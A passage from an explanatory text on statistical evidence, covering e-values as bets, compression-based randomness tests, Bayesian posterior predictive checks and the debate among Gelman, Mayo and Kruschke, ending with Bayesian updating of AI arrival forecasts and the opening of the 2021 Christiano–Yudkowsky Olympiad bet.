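The bettor in the last row never loses money, but nobody would sell her that payoff for £1, since its expected value under a fair coin is £13.20. At that price, her return of 7.5 times her stake would fall to 7.5/13.2, or about 0.57 times. If she could pick the exact sequence after the tosses, as the sure-thing hypothesis does, she would receive £2^100 every time, so the fair price would also be £2^100.

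She may still learn from the tosses if she uses only the earlier ones to bet on the next. Suppose that after h heads in n tosses she takes the chance of heads on the next toss to be (h + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate starts at 1/2 and moves towards the observed proportion. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, in any order, she has 0.91 times her stake. The bettor who spread her money evenly has the same amount, because the two bets are mathematically equivalent. Both have less than they would have had if they had known to bet on 0.6 from the start.

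Turning a p-value into an e-value can hide the same mistake. With a p-value of 0.057, we can't claim a payoff of 1/0.057, or 17.6, because we could have bet on a test at exactly that level only if we had known the result. The limit of 2.3 to 1 from the previous section has a milder form of the problem, because we choose the most favourable rival distribution after seeing the p-value. Vovk and Wang call this limit an overoptimistic bound and not a valid e-value. Averaging over the same family of distributions instead, as they suggest, gives a valid payoff of about 1.7.

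Bettors must fix the bet in advance, but they can decide later how to use the payoff. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines officials who can vaccinate the over-60s, the over-40s or everybody. If the vaccine does not work, these actions lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 units, and the officials want their expected loss in that case to be at most 1. If they take the strongest action whose loss multiplied by the p-value is at most 1, their expected loss is 2.6, because they have in effect let the data choose the significance level. If they instead take the strongest action whose loss is no more than the e-value, their expected loss can't exceed the expected e-value, which is at most 1.

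### Every bet has a rival

We have started with a rival and built a bet from it, but Shafer shows that the reverse is also possible. Take any payoff E with an expected value of exactly 1 under the hypothesis, and multiply it by p:

q(x) = E(x) × p(x)

These numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution, and E is the likelihood ratio q/p. Shafer calls q the *implied alternative*. The bettor may have had no alternative in mind when she chose the payoff, but her bet still does best, in a sense explained below, if q is true. When the expected value of E is below 1, Chugg and colleagues scale q up so that it adds up to 1, and E is then smaller than the likelihood ratio.

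A significance test is a bet that pays 1/α times the stake if the result falls in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. The one-sided 5 per cent test of our coin rejects fairness at 59 heads or more and has an actual α of 0.044, so it pays about 23 times the stake for 60 heads and nothing for 58. The bettor who fixed the alternative at 0.6 would receive 3.3 times her stake for 58 heads. The test's implied alternative is a coin that nobody thinks exists, one that always lands heads at least 59 times and gives the counts from 59 up in the same proportions as a fair coin.

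Neyman and Pearson's rejection region gives the best chance of a payoff of 1/α in a single test. Shafer recommends q/p instead because scientists often test a hypothesis many times and the payoffs multiply, so a single zero would lose everything. He follows John Kelly, who studied repeated gambling in 1956, in maximising the expected logarithm of the payoff, which determines how fast the money grows in the long run. If q is true, no bet has a higher expected logarithm than q/p.

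One way to judge a bet before seeing the data is to calculate its *implied target*, the payoff whose logarithm equals the expected log payoff if the implied alternative is true. For 100 tosses, the target is about 7.5 for the bettor who fixed the chance of heads at 0.6 and 3,700 for the one who fixed it at 0.7. Even if the chance were 0.6, 100 tosses would probably not give the first bettor conclusive evidence. The second bettor's actual payoff of 0.78 is far below his target, so 0.7 was a poor guess.

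Shafer finds an implied alternative in a test that Fisher carried out without one. In 315,672 throws of dice recorded by the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, fives and sixes came up 106,602 times, when fair dice should give about 105,224. Fisher calculated that chance would produce a deviation this large only once in about 5 million times. Shafer converts a p-value into a payoff with the formula 1/√p − 1, which gives roughly 2,000 here. He then works backwards from the payoff formula to the implied alternative, a distribution centred on 1/3, like the null hypothesis, but with large deviations in either direction much more common.

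Shafer chose this formula because it is easy to remember, and he thinks any such choice is arbitrary. *There are natural scores* (2021), a comment on his proposal, argues instead that the aims of a study, such as measuring information or making a decision, can justify some scores over others, and it calls for real examples of this. If this is right, someone who reports an e-value should also explain why they chose that bet.

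### Rejecting randomness because a file compresses

Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria for a measure of evidence. One criterion, *single hypothesis validity*, requires that we can give evidence for, or at least against, a hypothesis without comparing it with another. They report that the error-probability tradition, which goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, accepts this criterion and that likelihoodists explicitly reject it. Bayes factors fail it because they compare two hypotheses. In their assessment, p-values and e-values satisfy it because both are defined using only the hypothesis under test.

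Their main example comes from Ryabko and Monarev, who tested computer random number generators in 2005. The null hypothesis was that the bits behaved like independent tosses of a fair coin. Ryabko and Monarev compressed the output with standard programs such as zip and found that it shrank substantially, which truly random bits would almost never do.

To turn this into a bet, let n be the number of bits in the file and L(x) the number after compression. Kraft's inequality, a result from information theory, says that if no compressed file is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^−L(x) over all possible files is at most 1. So we can treat q(x) = 2^−L(x) as a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. A fair coin gives every file of n bits the probability 2^−n. The payoff is

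q(x) / p(x) = 2^(n − L(x))

Each bit the program saves doubles the bettor's money. If it shrinks an 8,000-bit file to 7,900 bits, she multiplies her stake by 2^100, or about 10^30.

Ryabko and Monarev did not have to specify an alternative to randomness. Their test implies one, under which a file's probability doubles with each additional bit of compression, but no one would propose this as an account of how the generator works. The generator computes its output from a formula, and Zip can detect some of the resulting regularity without revealing the formula.

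The example satisfies the criterion in the sense that the tester needs no hypothesis about what is really producing the bits. It fails in another sense, because zip detects particular regularities, such as repeated strings, which its designers chose because ordinary files contain them. Zip would not shrink a file of bits from a good encryption program, even though those bits are not random either, since a short program and a key determine every one. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that every e-value has an implicit alternative, but they distinguish alternatives that might be true from those that are only useful for building a bet.

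### Large payoffs and small ones

Chugg and colleagues claim that a large e-value counts against the hypothesis without necessarily supporting the implied alternative. Suppose a bettor bets against the coin being fair, fixing 0.9 in advance as her alternative probability of heads, and the coin lands heads 80 times in 100. She multiplies her stake by about 2.8 million. Someone who had bet against 0.9 on the same tosses, with 0.8 fixed in advance as his alternative, would have multiplied his stake by about 85. The tosses therefore give strong evidence against both fairness and the first bettor's alternative.

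The claim is right if "supporting" an alternative means giving us reason to believe it. The data still favour the 0.9 coin over the fair one by a likelihood ratio of 2.8 million to 1.

It is harder to say what a large payoff shows about the hypothesis itself. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2021) applies Fisher's disjunction that either the hypothesis is wrong or the outcome is strange. The disjunction has the same gap for e-values as for p-values, and Ville's inequality does not close it.

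A small e-value need not support the hypothesis. Someone who never bets has a payoff of 1 whatever happens, which is a valid e-value but provides no evidence either way. Suppose instead that 100 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. A zip archive contains nearly 100 bytes of headers, or about 800 bits, so compressing a record of 100 bits makes it much longer. A bettor who relied on zip would therefore lose practically everything, even though nobody would believe that the sequence came from independent tosses of a fair coin. A bettor who expected each toss to differ from the last with probability 0.9 would have multiplied her stake by about 2 × 10^25.

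One of Shafer's examples leads to the same conclusion. Under the hypothesis, a measurement has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The bettor's alternative is the same except that the mean is 1. If the measurement is 30, a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.00135, but the bettor multiplies her stake by only 1.34, because 30 is almost as unlikely under her alternative. Shafer considers the low p-value misleading if it is taken as support for the alternative. It would be just as misleading to take the low payoff as support for the hypothesis, since a bettor who had chosen an alternative with mean 30 beforehand would have multiplied her stake by 90.

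Vovk and Wang read small e-values less cautiously. Their 2021 paper uses a scale from Jeffreys on which a value below 1 means that the data support the null hypothesis. Applied to every e-value, this scale can give opposite conclusions from the same data. After 60 heads in our coin example, the bettor who fixed 0.7 has an e-value of 0.78 and would report support for fairness, while the bettor who fixed 0.6 has 7.5 and would report substantial evidence against it. The scale makes sense only for comparing fairness with the particular rival each bettor chose.

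Chugg and colleagues count a small payoff in favour of the hypothesis only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value against the alternative and the alternative is a genuine hypothesis about the world. The 0.7 coin meets both conditions, so a payoff of 0.78 slightly supports the fair coin over it. If the bettor had no particular alternative in mind, Shafer advises trying a rather different bet next time.

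### Betting on every computable rival at once

A bet may miss the true pattern, so we might try to bet on all patterns. The theory of *algorithmic randomness*, which grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the 1960s, shows how far we can do this. According to Vovk and Wang, Per Martin-Löf introduced an algorithmic version of p-values in 1966, and Leonid Levin did the same for e-values in 1976.

The bettor considers every rival Q whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Let K(Q) be the length in bits of the shortest such program, written in a fixed language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. She puts a share 2^−K(Q) of her stake on each rival. By Kraft's inequality the shares add up to at most 1, so she can afford all of these bets. Her total payoff against the hypothesis P is

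E(x) = Σ 2^−K(Q) × Q(x) / P(x)

where the sum runs over all the rivals. It is a weighted average of likelihood ratios, possibly with some money left unused, and therefore a valid e-value. None of its terms is negative, so for any particular rival Q,

log2 E(x) ≥ log2 [Q(x) / P(x)] − K(Q)

She is guaranteed at least the payoff of someone who knew in advance to back Q, reduced by a penalty of K(Q) bits, each of which halves the guaranteed amount.

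Suppose the shortest program for the 0.6 coin is 20 bits long. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the bettor who fixed 0.6 has gained 2.9 bits, since 2^2.9 is about 7.5. This is less than the 20-bit penalty, so the universal bettor has no guarantee of a profit from that part of her stake. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the gain is 29 bits, and she is sure to have at least 500 times her stake. If 100 tosses strictly alternate, a short program generates the exact sequence and gains 100 bits over a fair coin, far more than its penalty.

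The penalty also deals with the sure-thing hypothesis. For any sequence of 100 tosses, the rival that was certain to produce it gains 100 bits over fairness. But at most one sequence in 1,024 has a program of 90 bits or fewer, so for nearly every sequence the penalty cancels all or almost all of the gain. She gets a large payoff only if the sequence has an unusually short description, which fits the common suspicion of sequences with a simple pattern.

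Nobody can place this bet, because finding K(Q) requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. If we also allow rivals whose probabilities add up to less than 1, as zip's may, a computer can approach the payoff from below by running more programs for longer. It can show that the payoff exceeds, say, 1,000, but it can't in general show that the payoff is below a given limit. A real compression program is a weak but usable substitute.

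The choice of programming language matters too. Switching languages changes K(Q) by at most the length of a translation program, whatever Q is. This constant becomes negligible as the data grow, but it need not be small for 100 tosses. Someone could design a language with a one-bit program for a favourite sequence and give that sequence half the stake. Even a bettor who includes every computable rival therefore has to favour some of them over others.

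We can reject a hypothesis without knowing or stating the true alternative, but we still have to decide how to divide the stake before seeing the data, and any division implies an alternative. If a payoff has an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis and is sometimes above 1, it must sometimes be below 1. No bet can therefore be sensitive to every kind of departure from fairness without losing money on some sequences.

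### What likelihoodists and Bayesians would answer

For a likelihoodist, evidence is always a comparison. On this view, the zip example shows only that the bits favour one distribution over another, and calling the result evidence against randomness without naming an alternative adds nothing. Chugg and colleagues partly concede this, since no e-value can exceed the likelihood ratio for its implied alternative. They accept that strict likelihoodists may remain unsatisfied, because their own definition starts from the fairness of the bet rather than the likelihood ratio.

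Likelihoodists and bettors also disagree about when the alternative has to be named. For a likelihoodist, 60 heads in 100 tosses favour a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads over a fair one by 7.5 to 1, even if nobody thought of 0.6 until afterwards. For a bettor, 7.5 counts as a payoff only if she chose 0.6 beforehand. Both can be right, because only the bettor also claims a limit on how often she would see a payoff at least that large if the coin were fair.

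Likelihoodists could add that the e-value depends on who is betting, since three people who saw the same 60 heads reported e-values of 7.5, 0.78 and 0.91. Chugg and colleagues agree that this is a drawback, but reply that users of p-values also choose a test statistic and Bayesians choose a prior. This is fair, but nobody can interpret an e-value without knowing the bet.

When the hypothesis is simple, the bettor who spread her stake is using her weights on the rivals as a Bayesian prior, and her payoff is the Bayes factor against fairness. The two methods differ when the hypothesis under test contains unknown quantities. Suppose "fair" covers every chance of heads from 0.49 to 0.51. An e-value must then be a fair bet against each of these coins separately. The bettor who fixed 0.6 can bet against all of them and report her worst result, which for 60 heads is 5.1, against the 0.51 coin. A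 Bayes factor averages over the range instead, so it may be too favourable to the bettor if one particular coin in the range is the true one.

A Bayesian would mainly object that a payoff is not a probability. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a bettor who bet throughout as if the chance of heads were 0.6 has multiplied her stake by about 560 million. But if we knew that the coin was either fair or had a 0.8 chance of heads, we would still be almost certain that it was fair.

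In practice, few people would stick to those two possibilities after such a result. If they had given the 0.6 coin a prior probability of one in a million and the fair coin most of the rest, the 0.6 coin would now be over 500 times as probable as the fair one. For a Bayesian, a large e-value therefore counts against a hypothesis when the implied alternative, or another hypothesis that fits the data about as well, had enough prior probability. The prior needed is smaller when the e-value is larger.

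## Checking whether a Bayesian model fits its own data

After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a Bayesian who considers only a fair coin and a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads still favours the fair coin, although both make the result extremely improbable. Statisticians call a model class *misspecified* if none of its members is true. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the members, so the posterior can't show that all of them are bad. Some Bayesians therefore also simulate data from the model and compare them with the real data.

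### The least bad member of the class

Suppose a coin lands heads 50 times in a row and then tails 50 times in a row. We model the tosses as independent, with a uniform prior on the chance of heads. Under this model, the order of the tosses does not affect the likelihood, so the posterior is the same as for any other sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads. It centres on 0.5, with 95 per cent of the probability between 0.40 and 0.60. After 500 heads and then 500 tails, the interval would narrow to between 0.47 and 0.53, even though the data would be even stronger evidence against independence.

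The problem shows up when we count how often the result switches from one toss to the next. In 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, the result switches 49.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. This sequence switches once, almost ten standard deviations below the average.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that misspecification is the normal case in social science, where everyone agrees that all the models in use are false. In the 2010 version of the paper they describe what updating then does. Let q be the true distribution of the data and p(y | θ) the probability of the data under member θ of the class. The distance of θ from the truth is

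d(θ) = the long-run average, per observation, of log [q(y) / p(y | θ)]

(They print the fraction the other way up, which would reverse the sign.) After n observations, the posterior of θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) × exp(−n × [d(θ) − d*])

where p(θ) is the prior and d* is the smallest distance in the class. The posterior therefore concentrates on the members closest to the truth. It depends only on how much further away the other members are, so d* itself, the distance of even the best member, has no effect.

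For example, suppose each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.98. Among hypotheses of independent tosses, the fair coin is closest to the truth, at a distance of 0.595, and the 0.6 coin is at 0.616. After 1,000 tosses, this small difference reduces the posterior density at 0.6, relative to 0.5, by a factor of about 700 million. The true hypothesis gains on the fair coin by a factor of about 1.8 per toss, but comparing hypotheses within the class never reveals this because the true one is not included.

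Gelman and Shalizi add that the closest member need not be accurate about what we care about. In this example, 0.5 is the correct long-run share of heads but a very poor forecast for the toss after a tail, when the chance of heads is 0.02.

The posterior does not always settle, either. If the class contains only the 0.4 and 0.6 coins and the coin is actually fair, both are equally far from the truth. The odds between them are 1.5 raised to the power of the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses that difference is typically about 100, which gives odds of 4 × 10^17 to 1 for one of two false hypotheses. After enough more tosses, the odds will favour the other one. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* recommends methods that keep the models' weights away from 0 and 1 when we do not trust any of the models, because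 the closest one may still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

### Simulating data from the model

The statistician George Box proposed what we now call the *prior predictive check* in 1980. We draw a chance of heads from the prior, simulate 100 tosses with it and calculate a test statistic, such as the number of switches. After repeating this many times, we see how often the simulated value is at least as extreme as the real one. The check tests the prior and the likelihood together, because the simulated data come from the distribution

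p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

With the uniform prior, the simulated sequences switch 33 times on average, and about 2 per cent of them switch once or not at all. Nearly all of these come from coins so biased that all 100 tosses land on the same side. The check therefore gives a p-value of 0.02 for a sequence that nobody would believe came from independent tosses.

Box's check can be more useful when the prior is specific. In the batch where 999 coins in 1,000 are fair and the other has a 0.6 chance of heads, a coin that lands heads 70 times in 100 still has a posterior probability of 0.70 of being fair. But under the full model, the probability of 70 or more heads was only about 6 in 100,000, so we should suspect that we are wrong about the batch. The statistician David Bickel uses this kind of conflict to defend significance tests. *Bickel’s defense of significance testing on the basis of Bayesian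 model checking* (2021) reports that critics point to Bayesian models in which the null hypothesis stays probable despite a low p-value. Bickel replies that a sufficiently low p-value was already improbable under those models, so they may need revising.

In a *posterior predictive check*, we draw the chance of heads from the posterior instead. Donald Rubin described the idea in 1984, and Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed it in 1996. Each simulated dataset, written y_rep, has the same size as the real one and shows what the fitted model would produce if we could repeat the experiment. The p-value is

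P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

where T is the test statistic and larger values mean a worse fit. For our coin, fewer switches mean a worse fit, so we reverse the inequality. The simulated sequences switch about 49 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The lowest count in 10,000 simulations would usually be around 30, and the exact probability of one switch or none is about 5 × 10^-19. Here the posterior check is much more sensitive than the prior check because the 50 heads and 50 tails have already ruled out the very biased coins.

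Gelman (2011), in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, works through a sequence of 7 ones and 13 zeros that switches between the two only three times, about a third as often as the fitted model predicts (two-sided p-value 0.03). He also checks a regression model of US Congress elections by counting how often its prediction missed by more than 20 per cent of the vote. The model implied that this would happen in 0.4 per cent of districts, but it happened in 2.6 per cent of those with no incumbent standing and in 0.8 per cent of the others, far outside what the simulations could plausibly produce.

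### Using the data twice

A common objection is that a posterior predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting the model makes its simulated data more like the real data, so a bad model can pass.

The number of heads gives an extreme example. If a coin lands heads 100 times in 100, the posterior for the chance of heads moves close to 1, and about half of the simulated sequences are also all heads, so the p-value is 0.50. With 60 heads it is 0.52. When the chance of heads is unknown and has a uniform prior, no number of heads can be evidence against the model. To test whether the coin is fair, we have to make fairness the whole model. There is then no unknown quantity to fit, and the check gives the ordinary p-value, which is 0.057 for 60 heads.

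Other statistics are only partly affected. Suppose there are 32 heads in the first 50 tosses and 18 in the second 50. If the tosses were independent with a constant chance of heads, every arrangement of the 50 heads would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.009. A posterior predictive check on the number of heads in the first half gives a p-value of 0.13. The p-value would be below 0.05 only if the first half had at least 34 heads or at most 16. If the model is true and there are 50 heads in total, this happens about 6 times in 10,000, so the check is far more conservative than its nominal 5 per cent level.

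Gelman is not worried by this. He says in the abstract reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* that low power in such a check just reflects an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. That is a good answer for the 100 heads, since the model was built to fit any proportion of heads. It is less convincing for the uneven halves, because the model assumes that the chance of heads stays constant, and the check misses most of the evidence that it changed. Mayo would decide case by case, asking how double use of the data alters the probability of error. By that standard, the check on the halves is poor and the check on switches is excellent.

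We can also avoid the problem by fitting the model to some of the data and checking it on the rest. When we fit our model to the first 50 tosses, which are all heads, it predicts about 49 heads in the next 50. Those tosses are all tails, and the model gives that outcome a probability of about 5 × 10^-30.

### Why check a model that is already known to be false?

Gelman and Shalizi use these checks to argue against the usual account of Bayesian statistics, in which scientists learn by tracking changes in the posterior probabilities of competing models. They start from the premise that statisticians know their models are false before collecting any data, because they took shortcuts when building them. An honest prior probability that any of these models is exactly true would therefore be 0. They conclude that a model's posterior probability is not what a scientist needs to know.

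Gelman and Shalizi also have a technical objection to these posteriors. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, Gelman gives the example of a quantity that the data determine precisely and whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 barely changes our estimate. But if the quantity is close to 0, the model's average likelihood falls about tenfold, and its odds against any rival fall by the same factor. Lindley's paradox arises from this sensitivity to the prior. When two models seem possible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that includes both as special cases.

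The next premise is that checking is deductive. The prior and the likelihood are assumptions, and we use simulation to work out what they imply about the data. If the data violate those implications, something in the assumptions is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi admit that modus tollens would apply only if the implications were strict, but they claim that a very low p-value is still evidence against the model, and that we can obtain it without comparing the model with a rival. They compare this to physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies made it clear that Newtonian physics would have to change, although nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics.

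The final premise is that we learn from how a model fails. We learn little from the refutation itself, since enough data would refute any model. Gelman makes the same distinction between model checking and hypothesis testing in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014). In one of his and Shalizi's examples, researchers modelled how income affected votes for Republican presidential candidates. They let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. They plotted the fitted curves against the survey responses in each state and found that the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary, without calculating the probability that either model was true, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

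The example supports the claim about learning better than the claim about deduction. We can deduce what a model implies by simulating from it, but "the model is wrong" does not follow from "the data are improbable under the model", as Cohen's argument about members of Congress showed. This matters less for Gelman and Shalizi than it did for Fisher, because they already believe that the model is false and only want to find out where it fails.

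### Mayo asks what else could explain the misfit

In *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Mayo (2013) welcomes the move away from posterior probabilities but denies that checking is purely deductive. Because of the Duhem–Quine problem, an anomaly shows only that something is wrong somewhere. She also thinks that establishing an anomaly requires evidence of a reproducible effect, not just a single improbable result.

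She worries most about what researchers conclude from a low p-value. She asks how Gelman and Shalizi ruled out other sources of misfit before they concluded that the effect of income varied between states. The same problem arises with our coin, since at least three explanations fit the sequence far better than independent tosses do.

| Explanation of 50 heads followed by 50 tails | Probability of the exact sequence |
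|---|---|
| Independent tosses of a fair coin, the best member of the class | 8 × 10^-31 |
| Each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.98 | 0.0014 |
| Somebody swapped a two-headed coin for a two-tailed one, at a point equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence | 0.010 |
| Somebody tossed a fair coin 100 times and wrote down all the heads first | 0.080 |

We can't distinguish between the last three by the number of switches. Mayo therefore wants statisticians to list all of a model's assumptions and test them in a sensible order, using tests that rely on different assumptions. She would check the likelihood before the prior. She is also wary of relying on graphs, which Gelman and Shalizi prefer to p-values, because errors may look non-normal on a plot when the real fault is that they are not independent.

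A high p-value also needs careful interpretation, because it rules out only the faults that the check had a good chance of detecting. A check on the number of heads had no good chance of detecting any, so it rules out none. Gelman and Shalizi accept this limit and cite Mayo's notion of severity, but she points out that they don't explain how to calculate severity when the model is false. She also complains about jumping to a new model. They partly address this in practice, since they kept checking the model with varying effects and found after the 2008 election that it failed too. Repeated checks can expose a wrong replacement, but they don't show that the replacement was the best explanation of the original misfit.

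### Kruschke would estimate a larger model

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the posterior identifies only the least bad parameter values and that we need to look for misfit. But he thinks we should then use Bayes' rule to estimate a larger model that could explain the misfit, instead of calculating a p-value.

He illustrates this by fitting a straight line to 50 invented data points that curve slightly upwards. He measures the curvature as how far the points at the two ends lie above the line, minus how far the two middle points do. The p-value is 0.116, so the check doesn't reject the straight line. When he adds a term for curvature and allows for outliers, the estimated curvature is 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the line is clearly wrong.

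Next he looks for a fault in the larger model, which he used to create the data. He notices that the outliers seem to twist anticlockwise around the middle and invents a statistic to measure this. The p-value is 0.032, so a conventional test would reject the model even though it is true. An analyst who wants to reject or keep a model can try different statistics until one gives a suitable p-value.

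The examples are weaker evidence against checks in general than Kruschke suggests. His curvature statistic uses only four of the 50 points, so it was bound to have low power, and a better one would probably have detected the curve. The twist shows the harm of choosing a statistic after seeing the data, a practice an error statistician would also condemn. Kruschke is right, though, that a larger model tells us more. For our coin, we could add an unknown probability that each toss repeats the previous one and give it a uniform prior. After 98 repeats and one switch, there is a 95 per cent probability that its value is between 0.945 and 0.998. This interval excludes 0.5, the value for independent tosses of a fair coin.

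Kruschke checks only whether the estimate of the added quantity clearly differs from its value in the smaller model. He does not rank the two models by their posterior probabilities, because he shares Gelman and Shalizi's concern about sensitivity to priors. In practice he does much the same thing as they do, but he regards the p-value as superfluous. He also suggests that even spotting a pattern by eye may be a form of Bayesian inference, in which the mind would compare the patterns it can recognise, each with a prior. He admits that this theory of perception may be wrong, but his case for estimating larger models doesn't depend on it.

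### The humble Bayesian

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also argue that inference involves more than a distribution over hypotheses. Unlike Gelman and Shalizi, they would keep *Bayesian confirmation theory*, the view that data support a hypothesis by raising its probability, as the central method. A humble Bayesian calculates posteriors within a model class, then checks the models and asks whether the results can reasonably support a conclusion about the real world. On this view, the theory doesn't cover model checking, but it doesn't cover inventing models either, and nobody considers that a defect.

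This resembles the open-minded Bayesianism that Romeijn later developed with Wenmackers, where every posterior is conditional on the current list of hypotheses. It answers the objection that Bayesians can't question their own models, because they can do so outside the calculation. But it gives no threshold for how badly a model must fail a check before they should stop trusting the posterior.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "model" means. Denny Borsboom and Brian Haig argue in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church* (2013) that Bayesianism in philosophy is mainly about choosing between theories, not fitting models. A physicist may reasonably give relativity a probability, while a social scientist who assumes that income has a linear effect on votes may never have believed that this was exactly true.

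### Does noticing a misfit require a rival?

When Gelman announced the paper on his blog, a reader objected that checking a model is a shortcut for comparing it with others. The reader argued that the researchers must have judged that they could easily find a model with a much higher posterior probability when they said the first voting model did not fit. Gelman replied that it might be useful to see checking as approximate Bayesian inference, but that he was not assigning probabilities to hypotheses when he checked a model.

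Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, defend a view close to the reader's, that evidence for or against a hypothesis is always relative to another hypothesis. On their view, data that are improbable under every hypothesis we are considering are surprising only in comparison with some other hypothesis. Gelman concedes part of this in his 2011 article. He says that looking for a misfit may involve "some implicit consideration of alternatives", because we need a sense of which departures would be interesting, but he thinks this is very different from the complete probability model that a Bayes factor requires.

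The coin example supports both sides. As with Gillies's rule, we need a reason to count switches rather than heads. Here the reason is that tosses might influence one another or that somebody might have tampered with the record, so we do have rival hypotheses in mind, if only vaguely. Yet we can reject independence without giving any of those rivals a prior or a likelihood, and before deciding which of them is right.

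Kruschke's example of twisted outliers shows the risk of testing a model without a definite rival. Although the p-value was below the usual 0.05, he distrusts the result because he had cherry-picked the statistic just to prove the model wrong. An error statistician would distrust it for the same reason. Kruschke also gives a Bayesian reason, which is that the larger model he sketches to include the twist is so unusual that a sceptical audience might want a prior that favours the absence of a twist. If he had chosen the statistic beforehand and found the same twist in several new sets of data, the error statistician would have to accept that the original model was wrong. A Bayesian who had no model with a twist on the list could reach that conclusion only by looking beyond the list, as physicists did with Newton's theory before they had anything to replace it.

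## AI timeline forecasts with dates and probabilities

Advanced AI will arrive at most once, so we can't check a forecast of its arrival against hundreds of outcomes, as we can a model of coin tosses. For years, the only direct evidence about the forecast may be that advanced AI has not arrived yet. How much this counts against the forecast depends on the probabilities the forecaster gave and on the rival forecast we compare it with.

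Suppose forecast A gives a 40 per cent probability that AI will arrive by the end of 2030, forecast B gives 5 per cent, and we start with even odds between the two forecasts. If AI has not arrived by then, the likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.95, and the probability of A falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95), or about 39 per cent. If it has arrived, the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.05, and the probability of A rises to about 89 per cent.

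The missed date is also weak evidence against A under the other methods. No significance test would reject A for an outcome that A gave a probability of 0.6. At the 5 per cent level, a missed date can lead a test to reject only a forecast that gave arrival a probability of at least 95 per cent. Someone who bet against A with B as her alternative would have 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, times her stake. Arrival would be much stronger evidence against B, since someone who bet against B with A as his alternative would have 8 times his stake.

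The same missed date would support A if the probability of arrival under the rival had been 50 per cent instead of 5. It would then raise the probability of A from 50 to 55 per cent. Evidence against B builds up slowly as later dates pass.

| Date that passes without arrival | Arrival by then under A | Arrival by then under B | Probability of A, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 39% |
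| 2035 | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| 2040 | 90% | 15% | 11% |

If the predicted AI has not arrived by 2030, someone who holds forecast A will also lower their probability of arrival by 2035 from 70 to 50 per cent, without giving up A. A assigned 60 per cent to non-arrival by 2030, and half of that was for arrival in the next five years. A shift of this size follows from the original forecast, although people often mock forecasters who keep moving their dates back.

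### When one route is ruled out

A forecaster may estimate the probability of advanced AI by adding up the probabilities of several routes to it. Suppose a 40 per cent probability of arrival by 2030 consists of 30 points for larger versions of today's language models, 8 for a new learning algorithm and 2 for emulating a human brain on a computer. The other 60 points are for no arrival by 2030. If news then rules out the language-model route, the forecaster has to redistribute its 30 points, and the right way to do so depends on the news.

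| How the forecaster redistributes the 30 points | New algorithm | Brain emulation | No arrival by 2030 | Total for arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news (language models: 30%) | 8% | 2% | 60% | 40% |
| Equal shares | 18% | 12% | 70% | 30% |
| In proportion to what remains | 11% | 3% | 86% | 14% |
| Bayes' rule, after a shortage of chips | 3% | 1% | 96% | 4% |
| Bayes' rule, after a new algorithm overtakes language models | 56% | 1% | 42% | 58% |

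Redistributing the probability equally would make brain emulation six times as probable, although nothing has happened in neuroscience. Redistributing it in proportion to the earlier probabilities is correct only if the news was equally probable under each remaining possibility. A chip shortage would probably delay the other routes too, so the fourth row assumes that a shortage is four times as probable if AI does not arrive by 2030 as if it arrives by one of those routes. The last row assumes that the news is ten times as probable if the new algorithm will succeed by 2030 as if it will not.

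Keeping the total at 40 per cent and moving all 30 points to the other two routes makes sense only if the forecaster has evidence for the total that does not depend on the routes. The list may also omit a route nobody has thought of, and then the forecaster faces Barnard's problem of saying how probable the news would be under "something else".

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for a forecast on which they disagreed. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, and about the top 8 per cent of contestants win gold. Christiano, who set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a probability of 8 per cent. Yudkowsky gave at least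 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

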